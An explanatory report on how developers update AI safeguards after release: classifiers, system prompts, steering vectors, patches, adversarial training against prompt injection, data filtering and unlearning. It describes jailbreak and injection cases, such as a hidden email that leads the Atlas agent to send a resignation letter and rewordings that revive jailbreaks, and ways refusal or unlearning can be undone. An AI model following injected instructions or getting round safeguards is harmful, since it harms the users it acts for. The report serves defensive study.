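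Active monitoring also works too late to protect against the first use of a jailbreak, because it needs the main model's answer. But it can alert the developer to a new attack sooner. Analysts could then confirm the attack and add examples to the classifier's training set, perhaps after generating similar ones, as Peng and colleagues did. Piet and colleagues found that active monitoring would have caught three quarters of the successful jailbreaks that the weekly classifier missed. This is promising but rests on only about eight prompts (0.2% of 3,900 jailbreaks).

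### What a low false positive rate means at scale

A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds negligible. But if a service receives ten million harmless requests a day, the classifier wrongly flags

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10{,}000$$

of them every day. If the system blocks flagged requests, 10,000 harmless requests go unanswered. If people review them instead, at one minute each, the work takes 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour days. At the 1% rate in the table above, the number of false alarms rises to 100,000.

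Attacks are also rare, which makes this worse. Suppose the same service also receives 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day. A classifier that misses 0.3% of them catches 997 but also raises 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged request in eleven is a jailbreak.

This is also a problem for self-training. In the 2023 dataset, roughly one prompt in six was a jailbreak, so the same error rates would produce about 3,890 correct jailbreak labels and only 20 wrong ones. On the imagined service, however, most of the prompts the classifier labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless, and the next version would learn to block more like them. A developer could use a stricter labelling threshold or have people check a sample. Piet and colleagues stress that harmless prompts far outnumber attacks in practice, but they didn't test self-training on a realistic mix.

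### Learning new attacks without forgetting old ones

A classifier that trains only on the latest attack may stop recognising earlier ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Piet and colleagues avoid this by retraining on all the data so far, but the training set grows every week, and they expect the cost of retraining to become a problem over several years.

*AdaptiveGuard* describes a lighter approach. Its classifier is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million weights, tiny by current standards. To decide when it needs an update, the system measures how far each prompt lies from what the classifier already knows. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's internal representation of prompt $x$, the distance to class $c$ (safe or unsafe) is

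$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average representation of that class in the training data, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the representations normally vary in each direction, so a difference counts for more in directions where prompts vary little. If a prompt is far from both classes, the system treats it as new and trains on it, adjusting only a small set of added weights.

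The test covered ten types of jailbreak, including encoded text, a less common language and fictional scenarios. The classifier reached its best performance on each type after a median of two training prompts, although the slowest type required 38. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its starting value. Retraining all the weights stopped the attacks just as well, but the score on ordinary prompts was 80%, compared with 85% for the lighter update.

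These conditions were favourable because the researchers used only jailbreaks that the system had already recognised as unusual, and its original training had included about 17,000 other jailbreaks as examples of unusual text. They set the distance threshold so that 1% of the ordinary training prompts exceeded it. At that rate, ten million ordinary requests a day would produce about 100,000 false signals, each of which could start an update. In a further experiment, a single classifier learned all ten types in turn and blocked 100% of the test prompts. But the researchers tested each type right after the classifier had learned it, so the result doesn't show whether it still recognised the first type after learning the tenth.

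Sangfor's records are better evidence on forgetting because they come from a classifier in commercial use and cover six successive updates. For each update, Sangfor fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on data from all previous rounds. Starting from a fresh copy also lets it discard a bad update without affecting the next one. To limit the growth of the training set, it keeps only 50% to 70% of each new batch. It releases a version only if the F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 out of 100 and no earlier threat's score has fallen by more than 5 points.

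The first of the six threats was harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese. The classifier scored 96.7 on these after the first update and 96.2 after the sixth, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, so the later updates barely reduced its performance on them. But training on one threat did little to improve its scores on others. Its score on requests disguised as mathematical symbols started at 58 and had reached only 69 after five updates aimed at other threats. The sixth update, which targeted this disguise, raised it to 97.

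If that pattern is typical, a developer can't expect regular retraining to protect a classifier against techniques it wasn't trained on, and each new technique needs its own repair. Sangfor's staff used to make three or four repairs a month by hand, about half the rate at which new threats arrived in spring 2026. Threats arrived faster than in the 2023 data partly because Sangfor also counts newly harmful subjects and deals with techniques developed since then.

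Researchers have also tried to automate the search for new attack techniques. *GuardrailAgent* describes a system that periodically looks for new papers on jailbreaking, judges them by title and abstract, and adds the techniques to its knowledge base without human help. This should work for published attacks, but not for those that attackers keep to themselves.

### How long public jailbreaks keep working

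Evidence from 2023 suggests that fixes took months even for jailbreaks that anyone could find online, which should be the easiest kind to fix because the developer can find them too. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts and tested a selection of them on three successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Prompts from the largest groups succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version.

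The test questions included mild ones about subjects such as political lobbying, and the November version answered 41.6% of them when asked directly. Adding a jailbreak made an answer much less likely. With some jailbreak prompts, the model refused even to add one and one. Shen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI had probably introduced an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves, but they couldn't tell whether it was a separate classifier or a change to the model.

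The repair was also easy to get around. The most effective of the main jailbreaks still worked 47.7% of the time in November. After the researchers introduced typos into 10% of its words, the best version worked 85.7% of the time. On average, attackers needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's original success rate. Among real users, 28 accounts kept refining their jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

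Shen and colleagues also report that one of the five most effective prompts had been online for over 240 days. The high success rate for GPT-3.5 comes from the March version, so the 240 days show how long people kept sharing the prompt, not how long it worked.

In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that jailbreaks can keep working after they become public. They tested one posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier, and it still worked on many leading models, including commercial ones. They don't name the models or give success rates, so this shows that a public jailbreak can last seven months but not how common that is.

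More recent tests suggest that old jailbreaks work less well on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often with each generation. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examined 28 jailbreaks, most of which don't defeat the classifiers now in use. But those that do may be more dangerous than before. Jailbreaks used to make a model's answers noticeably worse, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost almost none of its ability under nearly all of the 28.

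Newer versions of a model aren't always safer. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a family of fixed attacks almost never worked on Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, while attacks that adjusted to the model's replies worked best. Across two other families of attack, 8.2% of attempts succeeded against the newer Fable 5.1, compared with 2.7% against Fable 5. Much of the difference came from simple persuasion in a single message. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a similarly mixed result for xAI's Grok. Version 4.5 no longer had the universal jailbreaks for biology that testers had found in version 4.3, but it had as many or more in every other field they tested. The testers found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

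All these figures depend on what testers count as success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. It succeeded 96% of the time when they searched the answers for certain keywords, but only 2.7% of the time when another model graded the content of the answers. A lenient test can therefore make a jailbreak that no longer works appear effective. Testing each prompt only once can instead miss harmful answers. When the researchers sent the same plain harmful requests 100 times each, the stricter grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

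## Retraining the model to refuse or resist

OpenAI may have made GPT-3.5 resist old jailbreaks in 2023 by changing the model rather than adding a classifier. A developer can change a finished model's behavior in several ways without building a new one. The lightest is to edit the system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before every conversation. A steering vector shifts the model's internal activity while it runs. An adapter adds a small set of new weights to the existing ones. The heaviest is another round of post-training on examples of attacks. Only adapters and post-training require training, and the amounts differ greatly.

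### Editing the system prompt

Changing the system prompt doesn't change the model's weights. It requires no training data, only a written instruction and a set of test conversations to check whether it works. Anthropic edited its prompt shortly before launching Claude Fable 5, after finding in tests that the new model handled long conversations about self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives results for Fable 5 with no system prompt and with the one for claude.ai, the company's own chat service.

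| Test | No system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Long conversations about self-harm handled well | 58% | 96% |
| Long conversations about child safety handled well | 88% | 96% |

The prompt helped most with self-harm, although the margins of error on that test were 14 and 6 percentage points. But refusals of harmless requests rose from about one in 10,000 to one in 200. The comparison covers the whole prompt, including older instructions, so it doesn't show the effect of the last edits alone.

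The new instructions in the prompt did little to stop the model from sometimes agreeing with users that self-harm was an effective way to cope. Anthropic is considering fixing this when it trains later models. The prompt also protects only people who use claude.ai, so developers who build on the API have to write their own.

Anthropic updates its system prompts and classifier settings on a different schedule from its models, so system prompts belong with classifiers when comparing update speed.

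### Steering the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. To make a steering vector, researchers typically run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as requests it refuses and requests it answers, and subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other. The result, $v$, is a direction associated with refusing. When the model is in use, the system adds this direction to the activations $h$ at one or more layers:

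$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and the developer can change it or set it to zero at any time. The same direction may also affect other things the model does, and too strong a push can leave the model unable to write sensibly. Steering also changes the activity that probes measure, so the developer would have to test any probes again.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a way to write such a direction into the weights. This is a form of model editing, in which the developer calculates a change to the weights instead of training the model. If $v$ has length 1 and $W$ is a matrix of weights, the edit is

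$$W' = W + \lambda v v^{\top} W$$

The term $v v^{\top} W$ is the part of the matrix's output that lies along $v$, so the formula amplifies that part. The edit suits the many fine-tuned versions of an open-weight model, some of which stop refusing harmful requests during fine-tuning. The researchers extract the direction once from the original model, store the edit as an adapter and apply it to the fine-tuned versions. They begin with $\lambda = 1$ and lower it only if a few test prompts show that the model has collapsed. In one test with Qwen, a family of open-weight models, they had to halve $\lambda$.

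### Adding a small set of weights

An adapter leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to them. In the common kind known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the addition is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. In the smallest version, called rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row, so the developer trains only 8,192 numbers. The training data consists of prompts paired with the answers the model should give.

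In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) want to fix safety flaws between major releases, which they say typically come only once or twice a year. They patch the model itself, whereas Piet and colleagues would update a separate classifier. The patch is even smaller than an adapter, consisting of 50 learned vectors that the system places before every prompt, much like a system prompt made of numbers instead of words.

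The researchers first train the patched model to copy the answers of a safer reference model, then use pairs of answers to train it to prefer the reference model's answer to its own. They compared the patch with two adapters on Llama-2-7B, a small and now old open-weight model, in a test of toxic language.

| Patch | Weights added | Training time | Fall in toxicity | Extra overhead in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
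| Adapter, rank 16 | 0.59% | 2.3 hours | 73% | 24% |
| Adapter, rank 1 | 0.04% | 2.0 hours | 69% | 22.5% |
| Learned prefix | 0.003% | 1.7 hours | 69% | 2.5% |

Toxic language isn't the misuse that worries developers most, but the researchers also tested the patch on three other small models, using 320 harmful requests. The patched models resisted about as well as the reference models they had imitated.

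Needing a reference model is a drawback because a developer that has just discovered a new jailbreak may not have a model that resists it. In that case, the model being retrained has no good answers to imitate until someone produces them another way.

Patches can also interfere with each other. Arif and colleagues first trained a patch against toxic language, which reduced the share of test prompts that led to toxic text from 100% to 43%. They then tried to add protection against gender bias:

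- Averaging the toxicity patch with a separate bias patch brought the toxic share back to 100%.
- Freezing the toxicity patch and training another one to sit beside it gave 83%, even though half of the new training examples came from the toxicity data.
- Training the same patch further, with the same mix of old and new examples, gave 58% and nearly eliminated the measured bias.

So even the best method lost part of the earlier repair. The paper nevertheless concludes that developers can combine patches simply by joining them, which is hard to reconcile with the 83%. A developer might do better to train a new patch each time on the examples from every earlier round, as Sangfor does with its classifier.

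The same experiment shows that a broken model can look safe. The bias patch alone appeared to eliminate toxic text completely, but the writing had become much worse, so the researchers don't count this as an improvement. Any test of a model patch therefore has to measure the quality of the answers as well as whether they are harmless.

### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used light changes of this kind in a commercial product, Fable 5, to keep it from helping other companies develop frontier AI models rather than to repair a jailbreak. The restricted work included building pretraining systems and designing AI chips. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning".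 Parameter-efficient fine-tuning includes methods such as adapters. Anthropic expected the changes to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The model would still answer, but less well, and users would not know when this happened. Fortune (2026) reported that critics felt a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them it won't. Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June and announced the next day that it would make the safeguards visible, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Under the new arrangement, classifiers pick out the requests and the system tells users when it falls back to Opus 4.8.

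Anthropic's explanation reverses the usual view of which safeguards are quick. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company says that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, "which takes time to get right". Anthropic says it could aim invisible safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives.

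However, much of that speed came from secrecy rather than from changing the model's behaviour. Someone who gets a mediocre answer instead of a refusal may not realise that a safeguard is involved, and so may not try another wording. Anthropic also needed some form of detection in both versions, because the system had to recognise the relevant requests before it could treat them differently.

According to Anthropic, early prototypes of the hidden changes also caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. The company doesn't say which of the three methods caused the failures. It also tracked signs of distress in the model, and the version of the changes it launched did not increase them.

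### The security update to ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI's update to ChatGPT Atlas is the clearest example of a developer retraining a model already in use. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can click, type and carry out tasks for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes the update and the process behind it.

The threat was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The user is the victim, not someone seeking hazardous knowledge. In OpenAI's demonstration, a malicious email contains instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's boss. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and sends the letter.

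OpenAI found new attacks of this kind before it saw them in use, through a loop with four stages:

1. Train an attacker. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a language model to write prompt injections.
2. Search for attacks. The attacker tries out each idea on a simulated copy of the agent, reads a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack several times before settling on a final version.
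3. Retrain the agent. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent to ignore the hidden instructions, giving priority to attacks that currently work.
4. Repair the surroundings. The records of successful attacks also reveal weaknesses in monitoring, in the safety instructions given to the model and in other parts of the system.

OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it has access to the agent's reasoning. It found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. Some of these strategies had not appeared in human testing or outside reports.

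The loop produced a new checkpoint (a saved set of model weights). OpenAI rolled it out to all Atlas users, together with stronger safeguards around the model, without having to wait for a new generation of GPT. This shows that a developer can repair the model as well as the classifiers between major releases.

OpenAI calls the process a "rapid response loop" but doesn't say how many days it took. Outside reports don't show this either. Fortune (2025) reported that by 23 October users had shown prompt injections working against Atlas, and that the company said it had systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. The December announcement came 60 days later, but it concerned attacks that OpenAI had found itself, and OpenAI doesn't say when it found them.

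OpenAI also doesn't report attack success rates from before and after the update. Because it changed the model and the surrounding safeguards together, outsiders can't tell how much the retraining contributed. OpenAI doesn't expect a complete solution, and experts quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) call the risks "a feature not a bug".

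### What adversarial training achieved in Gemini

Google has published some of the numbers for Gemini that are missing for Atlas. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 against the same kind of threat. Researchers wrote a wide range of conversations in which the model uses tools such as email. They then used automated attacks to generate thousands of hidden instructions that made the model leak private information.

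For each successful attack, they also needed an example of the right behaviour. They added a warning to the prompt that told the model not to expose private information, then kept the answers in which it ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. A separate model checked these answers. The final model learned to behave this way without the warning. This is one way to avoid needing a safer reference model, because the original model supplied the good answers.

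The researchers then ran new automated attacks against Gemini 2.5 to steal the user's passport details, letting each attack adapt to the new model. TAP and Actor-Critic write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for strings of random-looking text. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Tool and attack | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
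|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Attacks using random-looking text almost stopped working, but the best attack in ordinary language still succeeded nearly every time on the tool that was new to the model. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than 2.0. The researchers suspect that its greater capability made it easier to attack, since a model that is better at following instructions may also follow the attacker's.

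A test with fixed attacks would have made the retrained model look much more robust. When the researchers reused attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. RapidResponseBench can overstate robustness for the same reason.

Surprisingly, the warning that the researchers had used to create the training examples protected the model far more in the calendar test than retraining did. TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against the retrained model without the warning, 10.8% against the older model with the warning in its prompt, and 6.2% against the retrained model with the warning. The warning came after the untrusted text, and this position seems to matter, because most of the other defensive instructions the researchers tried helped only slightly. However, a model that obeys the warning may not pass on private information even when the user wants it to, for instance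 to fill in a form.

The retraining apparently did little damage to the model's general ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored as well as other top models on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* presents this result as a counterexample to earlier research, which had often found a small loss of general ability after adversarial training. But a popularity ranking is a coarse test that could easily miss a new tendency to ignore legitimate instructions in an email.

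Unlike OpenAI, Google delivered this training in a new model version. The training itself was similar, so the difference came from how each company chose to release it. Holding a fix for the next version delays it, even if the extra training takes little time.

Both companies plan to keep repeating the process. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to jailbreaks by training two models against each other. The attacker is based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and starts with strategies that GPT-4o extracted from published papers. Over repeated rounds, the attacker learns from its failures and looks for new strategies, and the defender adapts to them. The aim is to prepare the defender for jailbreaks that nobody has published yet. How well this works depends on what the attacker discovers. The Gemini researchers trained and tested with the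 same families of attack, and they say they can't quantify how well the model resists others.

Results on prompt injection may not apply to jailbreaks. A prompt injection usually has to make the agent perform one exact action, such as sending specific data to a specific address, whereas many different answers can count as a successful jailbreak. The agent can also learn that text in an email has no authority over it, but in a jailbreak the harmful request comes from the user, whose instructions the model is normally supposed to follow.

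### Fast repairs that leave the knowledge in place

The claim that only classifiers can be patched quickly is wrong if taken literally. A developer can rewrite a system prompt as fast as it can test the new wording, and small patches took about two hours to train on a small model. Another round of post-training on a frontier model takes more work, but the Atlas update shows that it doesn't have to wait for a major release. It may still be slower than retraining a classifier, but neither OpenAI nor the Gemini researchers report a figure to compare with Sangfor's 16 hours.

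These quick changes have a different limitation in that they alter what the model does but not what it knows. Training a model to refuse rewards a different response to a certain kind of prompt. Once the model gives that response, nothing in the training pushes it to forget the facts it no longer uses. For example, the edit in *Safety Direction Adapter* strengthens refusal when applied with a plus sign, and the same kind of edit with a minus sign weakens refusal without anyone reteaching the model the harmful material.

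Leaving the ability in place is no disadvantage for Atlas, because the agent has to be able to send emails. OpenAI only needs it to follow the right person's instructions. But if a model knows how to make a chemical weapon, the next jailbreak that works will expose that knowledge again. An attacker with an open-weight model doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can leave out the system prompt and the steering vector, discard the adapter, or fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. To remove the knowledge itself, a developer has to use unlearning or data filtering.

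## Removing knowledge and changing the removal later

Filtering training data doesn't change a model that has already been trained. During pretraining, each batch of text slightly changes the weights left by the previous batch. O'Brien and colleagues' models went through about 131,000 of these changes, and afterwards nobody could isolate the effect of one document and subtract it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal details from the training data for Beam, a new language model. Beam's developers plan to filter future training data for individual kinds of harm, but that won't change what Beam has already learned.

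### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

Most frontier developers do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). But when O'Brien and colleagues published their study in August 2025, none of the developers that had mentioned filtering had explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked. The filter in the study is therefore a better guide. It targets biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon. It has two stages:

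1. Keyword list. A language model picked out specialised terms from about 15,000 scientific papers that experts had classed as relevant to biological threats. The researchers kept 6,178 terms for which these papers accounted for at least 40% of the uses. Any document with two or more of the terms goes on to the next stage. The rest, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data.
2. Classifier. A small language model, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, scores each flagged document in chunks. The filter drops the document if any chunk scores above a threshold.

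The keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier restored many of the harmless ones but still made odd mistakes, such as removing an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19. Building and running both stages took 0.83% of the computation needed to train one model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of science and instructions. They measured biothreat knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing would be expected to score 25%, so the researchers made two harder versions. One leaves out every question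 that three other models could answer from the choices alone. The other hides the choices and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

They also varied how strict the filter was at each stage of training. The strict version drops every document that the keyword list flags, and the looser version uses the classifier to decide which of those documents to drop. The table gives average scores on the two biothreat tests and on four tests of general ability.

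| Filter on first 500 billion tokens | Filter on last 50 billion tokens | Biothreat knowledge | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Looser | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Looser | Looser | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Looser | Strict | 31.0% | 56.2% |

All four filters cut the above-chance part of the biothreat score by about 60% or more, with little effect on general ability. The update cycle is slow, but the removal is durable. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains the model on the missing subject. This was more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining withstood.

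### Redoing the filter

Suppose the developer later finds that the filter missed a subject, or a discovery makes a previously harmless technique dangerous. To remove the subject in the same way, the developer has to go through these steps:

1. Rewrite the filter. The developer needs labelled examples of the new subject, and experts may have to choose them. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover biology and other fields, cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, so that the classifier would recognise the subject outside scientific journals. By their figures, building the filter took about 70% of its computation and running it only 30%.
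2. Rescan the corpus. In this case that meant about 500 million documents.
3. Repeat pretraining. One run took about five days on 128 high-end chips. The project's pretraining, which included four versions of the long first stage, ran under a contract worth $476,000.
4. Repeat post-training. The new model has none of the refusals or other behaviour that the developer trained into the old one. O'Brien and colleagues skipped this step because they were not building a chatbot.
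5. Evaluate the model again, including on the subject that the old filter missed.

The filter's share of the time was much larger than its share of the computation. Filtering took a day and a half out of a total of six and a half, probably because ordinary processors do most of the keyword matching. For a larger model, though, pretraining dominates the schedule too. O'Brien and colleagues estimate the computation for a training run as

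$$C \approx 8.32\,PD$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens. If a developer trained a model with 100 times as many weights on 20 times as much text, training would take 2,000 times as much computation. On the same 128 chips, that would be about 27 years. This is why frontier developers need so many more chips. The filter would have only 20 times as much text to scan.

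A developer is therefore unlikely to repeat pretraining just to correct a filter. If it already plans to pretrain another model, it can add the new subject for little more than the cost of the first two steps. But the correction has to wait for that model, and the old one keeps the knowledge as long as it stays in use.

The new filter may also have to be more accurate than the old one. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites research on deliberately planted documents, which found that the number needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If hazardous documents work the same way, a miss rate that was tolerable for a small model could be too high for a large one, because the same miss rate lets more hazardous documents through in a larger corpus.

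### How late filtering can start

Redoing the filter would take much less time if the developer could keep most of the old pretraining and filter only the last part. In the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, the last 50 billion tokens made up 9% of the total, so repeating only that stage would have taken about half a day instead of five days.

Their results don't show whether this would work. All four filtered models in the table had a filter in both stages, and only its strictness varied. A developer can apparently relax the filter in one stage without losing much, but none of these models had first been trained on 500 billion unfiltered tokens. The researchers have released an unfiltered model from the end of the first stage, so anyone with enough computing power could test this.

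O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats in the last stage of training. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with wrong facts and mixed the results into the training data of filtered models, hoping to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biothreat tests. They suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. The experiment provides little evidence about removing knowledge late, because the models already lacked it, but it shows that late additions to the training data can backfire.

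### Unlearning as a shorter route

Unlearning avoids pretraining by starting from the finished model. A common method, representation misdirection (RMU), scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. It minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\lVert h - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}\lVert h - h_0\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal activity at a chosen layer, and $h_0$ is that activity before unlearning. The first term pushes the activity on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction $u$, with strength $c$. The second term keeps the activity on general text close to $h_0$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this term. Unlearning changes the model's weights, so the developer has to test the whole model again, as after any other retraining.

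Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, compared nine unlearning methods on recent open-weight models, including a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights. Qwen3.5 scored 83% on the full WMDP-Bio test before unlearning. The unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* scored only 53%, so Qwen3.5 had far more knowledge to remove. Only two of the nine methods brought Qwen3.5 below 50% without ruining its general ability. RMU did best, reducing the score to 44% while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, stayed at 82%.

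The knowledge came back when the researchers fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. Its WMDP-Bio score rose from 44% to 78%. O'Brien and colleagues saw the same weakness in circuit breaking, a related method that also disrupts the model's activity on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid its effect but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

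This is a problem for a developer that also fixes jailbreaks by retraining the model. A round of refusal training after the unlearning could restore some of the knowledge, although a small patch would use much less text than this experiment did. The developer would have to repeat the hazardous-knowledge tests after each round, and perhaps the unlearning as well.

A developer could also train a new model to imitate one that has gone through unlearning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites work in which such a model performed as well as one trained only on harmless text, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, those experiments used models with at most 500 million weights. This approach also loses the main advantage of unlearning, because the new model must be trained from scratch.

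### Unlearning one subject after another

A developer that patches a model by unlearning will do it more than once. In the simplest arrangement, each round starts from the weights the last one produced. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that every round after the first therefore begins with a model that is already slightly damaged.

Ren and colleagues illustrate how the damage could add up. If each round costs 3% of the model's general ability, then after 20 rounds the model retains

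$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

of what it had, a loss of about 45%. This is arithmetic and not a measurement, but they note that the loss per round is often well above 3%.

Experiments confirm that the losses accumulate. *MUSE* (2024) divided news text into four parts and had models unlearn them one at a time, and the models' general ability tended to fall with each part. In *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024), models unlearned four sets of science questions in turn. Two of the methods sharply reduced accuracy on other tests after the first set. With two gentler methods, accuracy had fallen by 20% on one unrelated test and 30% on another by the fourth set. *FIT to Forget* (2026) tested gradient ascent, a crude method that trains a model to predict the unwanted text badly. A single unlearning request did little harm to Llama-3-8B, but its accuracy had dropped rapidly after 25.

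Successive rounds also seem to do more damage than the same rounds would do separately. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares the two at equal levels of forgetting and finds that successive rounds reduce general ability more, with the gap growing over time. One reason is that earlier rounds may already have partly erased the text in a later request, so the usual amount of unlearning goes too far and damages other knowledge.

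Protecting a model's general ability can weaken unlearning. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that after four successive unlearning requests with a method called SimNPO, the model had lost 37% of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Adding a training term that separates unwanted text from the rest reduced that loss to 3%. But with the new term, the score for forgetting fell from 0.84 after the first request to 0.60 after the fourth, while with plain SimNPO it rose from 0.56 to 1.00. The two methods ended up about equal on a combined measure. The new term was also sensitive to its weight. When the researchers reduced the weight to 0.3, the model lost 87% of the knowledge it should have kept.

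A new request could also bring back what an earlier one removed. *ICCU* (2026) treats preventing this as a basic requirement for repeated unlearning, and says the order of requests shouldn't affect the final result. It assumes developers will collect requests and process them in periodic rounds, because updating the model for each one is impractical. Fewer rounds should mean less damage, but a hazardous subject stays in the model until the next round.

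Ren and colleagues mention a different solution, which is to unlearn the entire list of unwanted material at once every time. If the developer starts from the original model, as Sangfor does with its classifier, damage from earlier rounds can't accumulate. This requires a longer training job each time the list grows.

Most of this research is about deleting news articles, personal details or test questions, for which a company might receive requests continually. A developer concerned with weapons might add only a few subjects to the removal list during a model's lifetime. The experiments with four requests are more relevant to that developer than the one with 25, and they still show substantial losses.

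### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Changing the removal would be easier if the hazardous knowledge were all in one part of the model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to arrange this during training. A gradient is the list of changes that a batch of text would make to the model's weights. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the text's subject, so that knowledge of a chosen subject is stored in a chosen part of the network. The developer can then delete that part.

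Shilov and colleagues improved the method and tested how well it copes with mislabelled text. They reserve a small set of weights for the hazardous subject and apply three rules:

- Text labelled hazardous can change only the reserved weights.
- For text labelled harmless, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Text with no clear label trains the whole model in the normal way.

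After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Unlike filtering, this can also remove what the model learned from some of the hazardous text that nobody labelled. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, further text on that subject mostly changes those weights, even when no rule restricts the updates to them.

Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a model with 64 million weights, which they trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish played the part of the hazardous subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, without a label. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so the leakage was

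$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

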